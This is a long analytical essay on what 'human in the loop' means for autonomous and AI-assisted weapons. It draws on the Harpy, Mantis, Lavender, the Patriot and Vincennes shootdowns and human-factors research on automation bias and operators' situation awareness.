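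The councils could answer that they never meant the wider loop as a test. It shows where to look for control, and people need other standards to judge whether that control is good enough. For example, the councils cited the view of Article 36, a British campaigning organisation, that human control decreases when a weapon operates for longer, over a larger area, with a broader description of its targets, or among more things that fit it. Each of these increases the number of objects one order could cover. This answer is sensible, but it means that the useful standards are the limits on the weapon, and the loop adds little to them.

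In *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022), the councils AIV and CAVV dropped the loop terms because the terms had "not proved helpful" in international efforts to clarify the concepts. They kept their 2015 definition of an autonomous weapon but this time listed the Harpy as semi-autonomous. That category, borrowed from the French defence ministry's ethics committee, covers weapons that can't change their own programmed criteria or start using lethal force "without human intervention". The Harpy fits if launching it counts as the intervention.

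Dropping the word "loop" therefore did not settle which decision the councils meant. In the same report they adopted Sharkey's five levels as Amoroso and Tamburrini had developed them. At the fifth level, a weapon selects targets and attacks based on goals set when someone activates it, "without further human involvement". This describes a Harpy fairly well, but AIV and CAVV considered weapons at this level fully autonomous and unlawful.

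### Objections since 2024

The essay in Providence complains, among other things, that defence officials keep telling worried conference audiences that policy always keeps a human in the loop, when it does so only for nuclear weapons. It calls the phrase "in the loop" "deeply ambiguous" because the AMRAAM has a human in the loop if the loop includes the pilot's decision to fire, but not if it includes only the missile's choice of path. The point is correct, but the AMRAAM is a weak example. Few people would regard the missile's path as the decision that matters, and the pilot is clearly in the loop for the choice of target. The Harpy would have been a better example, because people disagree about whether describing a kind of target amounts to choosing a target.

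The essay's other objection is that the phrase starts from the machine's task and then fits the human in. If war is a human endeavour, planners should define the human's task first and then ask where a machine could help. This problem would remain even if everyone specified which loop they meant. An engineer who begins with the software's sequence of steps may well give the operator whatever task is left over, such as pressing a confirmation button.

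Heather Roff, who had helped develop the idea of meaningful human control, criticised the loop more broadly after a 2024 conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, she called it "an unhelpful conceptual construct". She argued that human control consists of the processes and rules by which people authorise and delegate the use of force, and has never meant physical control of the weapon. From slings to nuclear weapons, nobody has physically controlled a weapon after releasing it. If a human finger on a button were what mattered, an army would have to prefer an unguided mortar to a more accurate system that might do less harm.

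Her comparison with slings is a better argument against requiring a person to steer the weapon than against requiring a person to choose the target. A slinger cannot guide the stone but has usually chosen whom to throw it at, whereas nobody chooses the specific target a Harpy attacks. Control through processes and rules can also be interpreted as broadly as the wider loop. Roff and Richard Moyes, who coined "meaningful human control" at Article 36, placed it at three levels, before, during and after a war. Moyes had originally asked for control over "individual attacks", which at least specifies the decision to be controlled, although people may disagree about what counts as one attack.

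Roff showed that people need to specify what counts as the weapon as well as which decision they mean. She imagined an aircraft that flies to a set of coordinates, assesses the threats, picks one of its missiles, fires it and flies home. The autonomous weapon is the whole system, not the missile. An AMRAAM fired from this aircraft would behave exactly as it does when a pilot fires it, but no human would have chosen its target.

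British defence teams have a teaching card on the subject, *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, produced in collaboration with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, Dstl. The card repeats the AMRAAM example from Providence almost word for word, so it is not independent support for the objection. It adds that the human's involvement can change during an operation, which makes fixed labels less useful, and it lists six positions for the human: in, on, over, beside, out of and after the loop. The extra positions do not solve the problem, because a label such as "over the loop" still doesn't specify which loop. The card defines "in the loop" as requiring human input at every stage. By that definition the AMRAAM does not have a human in the loop, since the pilot contributes nothing after release, but the card treats the question as open.

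### Naming the process

Baum and Laux define being in or on the loop relative to a stated decision process. Their example is a self-driving car whose driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. The car also brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for anyone to correct it, so in the 2012 vocabulary the driver would be out of the loop for braking. Defining the terms this way makes it possible to say whether a human is in the loop for each function, a question that has no sensible answer for the car as a whole.

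Baum and Laux would not necessarily call the driver out of the loop for braking. If the driver can adjust how sensitive the brakes are, or the distance at which they act, Baum and Laux count this as an "anticipatory" way of being on the loop, in which a person sets limits beforehand. Unlike the wider loop, this excludes ordinary design. The person has to set the limits for a particular use of a system in operation, and be able to inspect the results and revise the limits. If this idea is extended to weapons, a commander who changes the Harpy's search area after seeing what the last one hit would be on the loop for the series of launches. An engineer who fixed the radar criteria for good before the army bought the weapon would not be, and neither would a soldier who buried a mine and left.

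Baum and Laux also note that anticipatory control does not extend to individual decisions. The commander influences which radars the Harpies are likely to hit but does not choose any of them. The label is also risky, because an official could shorten "anticipatory human on the loop" to "human on the loop", and listeners would imagine someone watching the weapons and able to stop them.

Naming the process works well for the drone that hunts howitzers. The army could say that the operator approves each battery and can veto each gun, while the software times each shot. Nobody would then need to argue over whether the drone "has a human in the loop".

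But someone still has to choose which process to name, and governments have an interest in choosing a flattering one. If the named process is the launch, every weapon that a person launches has a human in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, because a Harpy on its launcher attacks nothing until someone fires it. Naming the process also does not settle how specific the human's decision must be. An army could promise human approval for every "target group" and keep that promise by approving the swarm's launch at the tanks, even if 20 minutes later the swarm was attacking any tank within ten kilometres.

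## How much time the human has

"In the loop" and "on the loop" describe whether a person may act and what happens if they don't, but not how long they have to decide. An army could name its process as carefully as Baum and Laux ask, and promise that an operator can veto every shot a particular gun fires. That promise would be true whether the operator had ten minutes or half a second.

An operator can run short of time because the attack is fast, or because there are more decisions than the available people can make. Fast attacks are the biggest problem for operators of the guns and interceptors that protect ships, bases and towns.

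### Seconds to decide

The Phalanx, a gun that the US Navy has carried since 1980 to shoot down missiles at close range, can search for a threat, track it, fire and check the result by itself. It fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute, so if an operator takes one second to react to a mistake, the gun can fire 75 rounds in that time. The C-RAM is the land version, which the Army first sent to Iraq in 2005. If Singer is right that its operator has half a second to override it, reaction time takes up about half of that, because a person needs roughly a quarter of a second to press a button when an expected light comes on.

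Iron Dome's category implies more human control than the C-RAM's because its operator must approve each launch, but that operator may have little more time to think than the C-RAM's operator.

According to Human Rights Watch, the guns of Germany's Mantis can open fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target about 3 kilometres away. A shell travelling at a steady 300 metres a second, an illustrative speed a little below that of sound, would cover that distance in 10 seconds. That would leave about 5.5 seconds for everything else. In that time the rounds have to reach the shell and break it up at a safe distance, and the guns may need to fire a second burst if the first one misses.

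An operator with a veto can think during the 4.5 seconds the machine takes to get ready, without delaying the defence. If the machine instead needs approval at the end of the 4.5 seconds, the operator's thinking uses up part of the remaining 5.5 seconds. If the operator thinks for three seconds, the shell is 750 metres away by the time they decide.

In general the time left is *d*/*v* − 4.5 seconds, where *d* is the distance at detection and *v* the shell's speed. At 600 metres a second, only half a second remains. Above about 667 metres a second, the shell lands before the guns open fire. But a radar that detected the slower shell at 6 kilometres would leave 15.5 seconds, so the shortage is partly a matter of what equipment an army buys. (The 4.5 seconds is a trade-press figure. Army Technology describes the system as totally automated and its guns as firing "instantly".)

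Weapons are getting faster. Hot Air's *Coming soon to a battlefield* (2019) reported that within a decade missiles would fly near the ground at a mile a second, fast enough to cover 3 kilometres in less than two seconds. Robert Work, formerly the Pentagon's second most senior official, asked at what point in a war at machine speed "is the human an impediment?" But the same article gives a reason to keep the human, because one fast recognition system it describes identified objects correctly only 58 per cent of the time.

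During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery's computer misidentified a British jet as hostile, the operator did not override it in time, and the missile killed both crew members, according to Breaking Defense's *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018). The Army then ordered the batteries off automatic mode, but that precaution failed when one unit misunderstood an order. Breaking Defense calls the operator "the human in the loop", although an operator who can only override a decision is on the loop. Singer made the same correction in Brookings' *In the Loop*, writing that the human power "in the loop" was "actually only veto power". He added that Patriots shot down two allied planes that year and that there were only a few seconds to decide.

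More time does not guarantee a better decision. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 civilians. The airliner had been in the air for about seven minutes, far longer than a C-RAM crew has to respond to a shell. A Pentagon investigation cited by Human Rights Watch found that combat stress on the cruiser's crew may have played a significant role.

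### More alerts than people

Each decision may allow plenty of time and the operator may still have too little, because other decisions are waiting. A simple formula gives the number of supervisors that a group of weapons needs:

supervisors = systems × alerts per hour × seconds per alert ÷ 3,600

Suppose, for illustration, that 12 systems each raise 15 alerts an hour and a supervisor needs 30 seconds to assess each one properly. That makes 12 × 15 × 30 = 5,400 seconds of work every hour. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the army needs 1.5 supervisors, which in practice means two, each busy three-quarters of the time.

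If the army assigns only one supervisor, that person can examine 120 of the 180 alerts each hour. If the supervisor has only a veto, the attacks prompted by the other 60 go ahead unexamined. The supervisor could keep up by cutting the time per alert from 30 seconds to 20, and the army's records would then show that a human had reviewed every alert.

The formula uses averages, but attackers prefer to fire many weapons at once. If all 12 systems raise an alert in the same second, a single supervisor who spends 30 seconds on each reaches the last one after five and a half minutes. An army can shorten this queue by hiring more supervisors, but none of them would have longer than the shell's flight to decide, so even a well-staffed Mantis battery would have only seconds per shell.

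Automating routine work may not relieve the people who remain. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) note in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that designers expected automation to reduce the load on overseers, but that several studies found it condensed and intensified their work instead.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

An Israeli intelligence officer who checked people marked for assassination by an AI system said in 2024, "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage." The officer described doing dozens a day with no added value "apart from being a stamp of approval". The check was only to make sure that the marked person was male, according to a passage that Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) reproduces. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, reported for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call that the Israeli army had used the system, called Lavender, to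 mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. The investigation relied on six intelligence officers and put the list at 37,000 people, according to TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza*.

If this is accurate, a person authorised each target, so the human was in the loop. By the officer's own numbers, checking sixty targets at 20 seconds each took 20 minutes. Unless other duties filled the rest of the shift, the officer could have spent several times as long on each name.

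Checking all 37,000 names on the list for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts for one person. At half an hour a name, 100 analysts would need about 23 working days. An army at war may not have 100 analysts to spare, but it can decide whether to fix that shortage. The pressure apparently came from superiors. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* cites officers who told The Guardian that before 7 October 2023, several people would discuss an individual target and a legal adviser would sign it off. After that date, one officer said, they were "constantly being pressured" to bring more targets.

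The Israeli military rejected this account. In a statement to The Guardian, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom the army may attack. It said army directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and require an assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each one. In June 2024, according to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), the military added that analysts using Habsora, a related system that suggests targets, must also obtain an authorised officer's approval.

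These accounts conflict on what Lavender was, but less on the checks, because the military described what its directives required and the officers described what they did. An independent examination can last 20 seconds, and the military's statement did not specify how long analysts spent on theirs. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the systems, but concludes from the available evidence that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

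Even if the officer's figure is right, it covers one officer's work at one stage. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, places Lavender early in the chain leading to a strike. Other people may have spent longer on finding the person, choosing a bomb and estimating how many civilians it would kill. But someone estimating civilian deaths does not necessarily check again whether the suspect belongs to Hamas, so time spent later would not make up for a hasty identification.

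Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI gave mass bombardment "the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions". An officer's signature for every target would add to that appearance whether the review took 20 seconds or a day.

### A thousand targets in a day

Armies are much more likely to publish how many targets they find or strike than how long anyone spent on each. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli military chief, said that in May 2021 a machine helped raise target production in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* points out that strikes and approvals did not necessarily rise with production.

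The United States announced a similar figure at the start of its war with Iran. At a briefing on 2 March 2026, two days into the campaign, General Dan Caine, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that the attack had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (Department of War transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*). Defense One (2026) took the same number from the military's own fact sheets and statements, so it is not an independent count.

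A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but the decision on each could have taken much longer, because many people work at once and most of the work can come earlier. To take an invented example, if 200 analysts had each spent ten hours on the 1,000 targets, each target would have had an average of two hours of an analyst's attention. Caine described the campaign as the culmination of "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against this set of targets, and said that missiles fired from a distance had hit hundreds of pre-planned targets.

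Later figures fit his account. The military counted more than 1,250 targets after 48 hours, according to WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*, which suggests about 250 on the second day. By 6 April the total in CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) was more than 13,000, or about 350 a day. The first day's total was roughly three times that average, as one would expect if the military was working through a list it had prepared, although the number of available aircraft and missiles matters too.

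Homeland Security News Wire attributes the tempo partly to AI-assisted systems but doesn't specify which systems or how much they contributed. The total doesn't show whether these systems shortened the checks or did work that freed people to check more carefully.

Long planning doesn't settle the matter in the army's favour either, because a building that an analyst spent a week studying in 2024 may be a clinic by 2026. Checking it again shortly before the strike protects the people inside, but neither the years of planning nor the daily total shows how long that check took, or whether it happened for every target.

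### During, after and before

Baum and Laux sort the ways of being on the loop by when the person acts. In synchronous oversight, a person watches in real time and can intervene at once. In asynchronous oversight, a person reviews what the system did at intervals, such as once a day, and changes how it will behave in future. In anticipatory oversight, the person sets limits beforehand. Applied to a gun that defends a base, they look like this:

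| Kind of oversight | What the person does | Effect on the next shot |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | An operator watches the screen and can press a stop button. | Can stop it, if there is time |
| Asynchronous | An officer studies last night's firings each morning and adjusts the settings. | None until the settings change |
| Anticipatory | A commander marks areas of sky into which the gun may not fire. | Stops it if it would enter one of those areas |

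A slow review can still be synchronous. If an officer goes through 40 proposed targets in the evening and no strike takes place until the officer has finished, Baum and Laux count this as synchronous oversight with a delay, because the officer can still prevent each strike. If the strikes happen first and the officer reads about them the next day, the oversight is asynchronous, even if the officer spends just as long on the list.

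Asynchronous oversight is attractive because the reviewer doesn't have to keep up with the machine. Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors who oversaw an AI study assistant for three months as it talked to 159 students. The tutors read logs of the conversations and commented on at least five a week. The course's lecturer used the comments to update the assistant only once, wanting to judge their quality first, and the tutors remained unsure whether their work made any difference. The study is small and civilian, but an officer who reviews attacks and never learns whether the settings changed could have the same doubt. Delay also does more harm with weapons, because a tutor can correct a wrong answer the following week, but a review after an attack can only help protect people from later ones.

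### Whether early decisions can replace lost seconds

Baum and Laux think anticipatory oversight may still work where a system is too fast, too opaque or too busy for anyone to correct it as it runs. In this kind of oversight, a person has time to set the limits and asks whether they are tight enough, rather than whether each decision was acceptable.

Considering some facts in advance works very well. The commander of a base knows where the runway and the nearest village are, and neither will move during an attack. If the commander spends an hour choosing settings and the gun then fires at 100 shells, that is 36 seconds of human thought per shell, far more than an operator could have given any of them as it fell.

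But the hour helps only with what the commander can foresee. None of it can be used later to examine the one object in the hundred that turns out to be a jet. A rule that the gun may fire only at missiles would not have saved the British crew in 2003, because the Patriot's computer had misidentified their aircraft, and such a rule fails whenever the computer's classification is wrong. A closed corridor for friendly aircraft works better because it depends only on an object's location, so it still protects an aircraft that the computer has misidentified. Its weakness is that an enemy who discovers the corridor can send missiles down it.

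Limits also go out of date. A commander who authorises attacks on vehicles along a road at noon may know that no civilians are using it, but by evening families may be fleeing along it. Short time limits help because they make someone check again, though each check uses some of the human attention that the arrangement was meant to save. Ayeza Areej writes in Homeland Security News Wire that systems that keep learning after deployment can change their behaviour in conditions that nobody tested. A commander who set limits based on the tests would then be relying on results from before the machine changed. Areej wants limits on where and when such systems operate, continuous monitoring, and a reliable way to deactivate them.

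So decisions made in advance can make up for the lack of time during an attack if the surroundings are stable and the targets are hard to confuse with anything else. They work poorly if an important fact, such as who is in the house, becomes known only just before the strike.

### The case for fast defence

Defenders of automatic guns can argue that decisions made in advance work well against shells falling on a base. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects, and a mortar shell in flight is neither and can't surrender. Fast interception also saves lives. The Pentagon credited Iron Dome with stopping scores of missiles that would have killed Israeli civilians, and Caine reported that hundreds of ballistic missiles were intercepted in the first days of the war with Iran. On this view, little supervision during the attack may be lawful and wise if commanders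 have prepared carefully and someone can switch the gun off.

Human Rights Watch did not expect its proposed ban to cover such guns, but it noted in 2012 that a successful interception over a populated area can shower people with shrapnel. A commander can weigh much of that risk in advance, though, when deciding where to put the guns and in which directions they may fire.

The reply is strongest for shells and rockets and weaker for anything that might have people in it. A Patriot battery needs more supervision than a Mantis because aircraft fly where its missiles do. In IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?*, Singer predicted that automation would spread wherever speed is key, including in a fight between drones and one between a robotic boat and a submarine. Drones have nobody aboard, but a submarine usually has a crew, so a mistake in the second fight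 could kill them even if both fights require the same speed.

Little of this argument applies to a list of suspects in Gaza. If a suspect leaves a house before an analyst has finished checking, the army may lose its chance to attack, which is a real military disadvantage. But the situation is rarely as urgent as a shell ten seconds from a barracks, and an army can usually give its analysts half an hour to check each name if it wants to.

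## What the human knows

More time helps an operator only if the operator can work out what the machine is doing. In human factors, the study of how people work with machines, someone who has lost track of an automated system is "out of the loop". In arms policy, the same phrase describes a design in which nobody approves or supervises an attack. A soldier with a working stop button can therefore be on the loop in the arms-policy sense but out of the loop in the human-factors sense, and so not realise that it is time to press the button.

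*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) gives the example of an Eastern Airlines crew who were concentrating on a red light in the cockpit. They did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending, and it crashed in clear weather. The pilots could have taken control at any moment, but they didn't know they needed to.

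Psychologists say such a crew has lost situation awareness. Mica Endsley, the engineer most associated with the idea, divides it into perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. An air-defence operator may see a new symbol on the screen without understanding that it is on the route an airliner flies every morning, or may understand this but not anticipate that the aircraft will turn away within a minute.

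In the human-factors paper *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) use "out of the loop" for anyone removed from direct, real-time control, including a person whose job is to accept or reject a computer's actions. In arms policy, that person is in the loop if the weapon needs their acceptance to act.

### The tasks that automation leaves behind

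*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation of how people lose track of an automated system. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about chemical plants and similar industries. She argued that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible, but leaves them the tasks the designer can't work out how to automate. Usually the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

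Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator who changes a setting by hand moves the process smoothly to its new level, while a beginner makes it swing above and below that level. An operator who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner. But operators take over only when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

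The operator also needs to know what has been happening. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to step in knows much less. Schwarz cites data suggesting that a driver who takes over from a highly automated car may need about 15 seconds to get it under control and up to 40 to stabilize it fully. If Singer is right, the operator of a C-RAM has half a second to intervene.

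Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Designers therefore add alarms, but somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot corrected for a failing engine, so the pilot did not know the engine was failing. The aircraft then stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it, seconds before it would have hit the water.

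Bainbridge's most serious objection is that checking a computer's decisions is "an impossible task" for a person. An army installs a computer because it decides faster and takes more factors into account than a person can, and then asks a person to make sure that it has decided correctly. The person can't repeat the calculation in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

Bainbridge's argument fits automatic guns well. Suppose a gun shoots down rockets for eleven months without a mistake, and then its computer misidentifies a friendly jet as a rocket. The operator has spent those months letting the gun fire and has had no practice in stopping it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to intervene in them.

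Bainbridge argued from other people's studies and did not report an experiment. She thought operators could recover some of what they lost by running the process by hand for a short time each shift or practising on simulators, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Designers could also make the computer work at a pace and by methods that a person can follow. This might suit software that proposes targets for tomorrow, but not a gun that has to shoot down a shell ten seconds away. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. Deciding not to install a gun at a base would not remove the danger, because the base would still be shelled.

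### Testing people who watch machines

In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris tested whether the amount of control people keep affects how much they understand. Their participants made decisions in a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a computer program that applies rules to reach a recommendation. The five conditions correspond closely to the arrangements that later appeared in arms policy:

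| Condition | What happened | Nearest term in arms policy |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The person decided without help. | None, since nothing is automated |
| Decision support | The system made recommendations and the person chose. | Human in the loop |
| Consensual | The system acted if the person consented. | Human in the loop |
| Monitored | The system acted unless the person vetoed it. | Human on the loop |
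| Full automation | The system acted by itself. | Human out of the loop |

When the expert system then failed and the participants had to decide for themselves, those who had lost situation awareness took longer. Participants in the automated conditions still perceived the facts but understood their meaning less well. Those who had kept more control lost less of this understanding. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had stopped working on the problem and were passively taking in the computer's answers.

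The result gives some support to the three categories, because the operator's role affected what the operator knew. It also suggests that requiring a person's approval only partly protects that knowledge, since someone who consents to a computer's choice hasn't worked it out themselves. But the experiment was a laboratory task with no lives at stake.

The person's other tasks matter too. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues gave non-pilots a simulated flight with three jobs: keeping the aircraft on track, managing fuel and watching for faults. According to Gouraud and colleagues, participants who did everything by hand detected more than 70 per cent of the faults. When automation watched for faults and participants had to catch its failures while doing the other two jobs, they detected far fewer. There was no such drop when supervising the automation was their only job.

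The US Air Force wanted people on the loop partly so that one pilot could supervise four aircraft, but Parasuraman's participants supervised well only when they had nothing else to do. Giving an operator only one quiet screen to watch doesn't solve the problem either, because of the half-hour limit on attention that Bainbridge cited. In another experiment that Gouraud and colleagues describe, pilots in a flight simulator were more likely to think about unrelated matters when the level of automation was high and they were not interacting with it.

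Critics of automation also have to count its benefits. Kaber and Endsley had thirty students remove coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached its centre, at ten levels of automation. More boxes reached the centre when students worked entirely by hand than at any other level. Students removed the most boxes when the computer helped to carry out their choices but left the strategy to them, and fewer when it also helped to devise the strategy. A weapon designer might conclude that a person should choose the targets and let software do the aiming, though removing boxes from a screen is very different from choosing targets for a weapon.

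*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment closer to combat, in which twelve professional pilots had to keep an aircraft on track while identifying targets, selecting weapons and releasing them. In one condition, the computer did all the targeting. In another, it located and identified the target but the pilot controlled the weapon's release, which would put a human in the loop. Pilots stayed on track less accurately when they did all the targeting themselves than in either automated condition, so automation improved their flying even when they kept the final decision.

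*Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants* reports that under high automation, people's eyelids opened about 1.4 millimetres less, which the researchers took as a sign that the occupants might be growing lax. This is indirect evidence, since people with drooping eyelids may still be aware of their surroundings.

More automation usually helps while it works, but leaves people worse off when it fails. Some researchers compare this pattern to felling trees, in a phrase repeated in *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction*: "the higher they are, the further they fall". It is uncertain whether a middle level of automation combines the benefits of high and low automation. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the results of the few systematic studies as "somewhat mixed".

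### Trusting the machine too much or too little

An operator who is paying attention may still defer to the machine, even when other evidence contradicts it. This automation bias can make people act on a false alarm, or fail to act because no alarm sounded. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for the second error in a simulated flight task. Participants with ordinary gauges alone responded to about 97 per cent of the events they were meant to catch. Participants who also had an automated aid responded to only about 59 per cent of the events that the aid missed, although they had the same gauges.

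Colin Holbrook, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Merced, and his colleagues tried a military version in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they decided whether it showed an enemy to be killed. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their decision. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, the level of chance.

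The participants were civilians, and they couldn't look at an image again after it disappeared. If they assumed the robot had a better memory, it was reasonable to change their minds, but they were wrong to assume this without evidence. Real operators may be in the same position when the machine has processed more data than they can see.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave an aircraft-identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those with a little more knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If the same is true of soldiers, a short introduction to AI could make them more likely to rely on it too much. But soldiers get much more training than survey participants, so the results may not apply to them.

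Distrust also causes problems. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when they had seen the algorithm do better. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because operators otherwise switched the plant to manual control. She also cited an experiment in which computer help made results worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

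A weak review stops few errors. If software makes 1,000 recommendations and 10 per cent are wrong, reviewers who catch a fifth of the errors stop 20 and let 80 through, which is 8 per cent of the total. In general, if *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong and *c* is the share of errors that reviewers catch, the errors that get through make up *e*(1 − *c*) of all recommendations.

Now suppose the reviewers are suspicious but no better informed, and reject a fifth of everything. They still stop 20 bad recommendations, but they also reject 180 of the 900 good ones. Of the 800 that remain, 80 are wrong, so the error rate is 10 per cent, the same as with no review. The reviewers have reduced the number of attacks without making the remaining ones more accurate, because they cannot tell good recommendations from bad.

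### Two shootdowns

The official inquiry into the *Vincennes*, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's equipment had largely worked but the crew had misread it. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. A sailor reported a radio identification code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The investigators thought he had probably picked up the code from a military aircraft on the ground, because he had left his equipment pointing at the airport.

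After that, some of the crew treated the airliner as an F-14. They reported that it was descending towards the ship and gaining speed, but recordings from the ship's Aegis air-defence system showed it climbing steadily. The aircraft did not answer the ship's radio warnings. Captain Will Rogers authorised the launch, and two missiles destroyed the airliner. Fogarty's investigators used the term "scenario fulfillment" to mean that crew members seemed to have fitted the data to the attack they were expecting. Later analysts proposed another cause for the false report of a descent. The computers had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to a different aircraft, which was descending, so someone who asked about the old number would have received that aircraft's data.

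People selected the target and approved the attack, so a human was in the loop. As the category implies, nobody would have died if Rogers had held fire. People who regard a human in the loop as a safeguard usually expect the person to catch the machine's mistakes, but on the *Vincennes* the crew was wrong about the airliner's altitude, although the machine's data were correct. Nobody can tell whether Aegis would have fired on the airliner in automatic mode, because that would have depended on the criteria and the identification the crew had entered.

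The Patriot shootdowns in Iraq in 2003 went wrong in almost the opposite way. On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The British board of inquiry reported that the crew saw the symbol for such a missile, sent an electronic query asking the aircraft to identify itself, and received no reply. The board thought the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, so the crew did not have the wider picture of which aircraft were in the air. According to the board, Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

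The board wrote that the crew launched the missile, which would put a human in the loop, while Breaking Defense's account puts the human on the loop. In either case, the crew's main evidence about the aircraft was the symbol the computer had chosen.

Eleven days later another Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 fighter and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and published a summary in January 2005. The board found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. It thought this approach made sense against heavy missile attacks but suited the war in Iraq poorly, because almost everything in the sky was friendly. Coalition aircraft flew about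 41,000 sorties, whereas Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles.

The board estimated that Patriot radars might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they made three million observations and the computer misidentified the aircraft as a missile once in every million, there would be three errors. An operator could work through the whole war without seeing one, and so have good reason to trust the symbol even when it was wrong. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, along with new software, displays and training.

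A supervisor "on the loop" should be able to stop a mistaken engagement, and in a narrow sense the Patriot crews could. But they would have needed some reason to doubt the computer, and the categories do not cover what an operator can see. "Out of the loop" comes closest to describing the attack on the Tornado, which went much as it would have with nobody there. The term fits only in its human-factors sense, though, because the Patriot crew was at its post.

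### Judging with the machine or through it

Baum and Laux distinguish approving from correcting, and also ask whether the person forms a judgment independently of the machine or through it, because two people with the same power over a decision can differ in this. They call the first arrangement complementary and the second hybrid.

In a complementary arrangement, the machine adds information, but the person could in principle reach the same judgment by other means. Baum and Laux give the example of a judge who receives a computer's estimate of the risk that a defendant will reoffend and weighs it with the facts of the case. In a hybrid arrangement, the person could not have formed the judgment without the machine. A surgeon whose display overlays computer-generated tissue boundaries on the patient sees risks that would otherwise be invisible. They treat the difference between the two arrangements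 as a matter of degree.

Since either kind of judgment can go with either approval or a veto, there are four combinations. With weapons, they might look like this:

| | Independent of the machine | Through the machine |
|---|---|---|
| The person must approve | An officer checks a proposed target against a report from a soldier who can see it. | A crew approves a launch because the screen shows the symbol for a missile. |
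| The person can veto | A supervisor watches the sky and the flight schedules, and stops the gun if they conflict with its choice. | A supervisor has used the system's threat scores for years and now thinks of danger in the same terms. |

The supervisor in the last cell is the hardest to recognise. Baum and Laux describe a clinician like this, who oversees an intensive-care warning system and, after long exposure to it, assesses patients' risks in much the same way as its models. The clinician can still override an alert, but does so using ideas partly learned from the system. Baum and Laux think this weakens oversight, because an overseer must be able to assess the system at least partly from outside it.

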